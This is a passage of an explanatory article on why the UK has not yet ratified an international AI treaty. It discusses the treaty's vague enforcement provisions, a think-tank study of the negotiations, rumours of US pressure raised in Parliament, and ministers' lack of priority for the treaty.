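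Sceptics can also use this flexibility as an argument against the treaty. Browne said that its enforcement procedures were "somewhat vague", and a government that chose weak measures for private companies would face little more than questions and recommendations from other Parties. A study of the negotiations by GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, describes the treaty as a mixture of binding commitments and compromises made to reach consensus. Ratification might therefore change little if ministers declared that existing law was good enough. That possibility gives Clement-Jones good reason to keep asking about implementation as well as the date of ratification. It is a poor reason not to ratify, though, since a treaty that required so little would also be easy to join.

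Foreign politics may have contributed to the delay. Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that the UK was becoming less willing to work with other countries on AI because it wanted a technology deal with the United States. Narayan replied that the UK was still working with many governments and mentioned his recent meetings in India. Rook did not connect the rumours to the treaty, and searches have found no evidence that American pressure has delayed ratification.

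More likely, the UK has not ratified because ministers have not made the treaty a priority and have yet to decide what to do about private companies. No minister has named a legal obstacle, and Narayan said there were no significant ones. The other signatory states have not ratified either, so the government has had little outside pressure to hurry.
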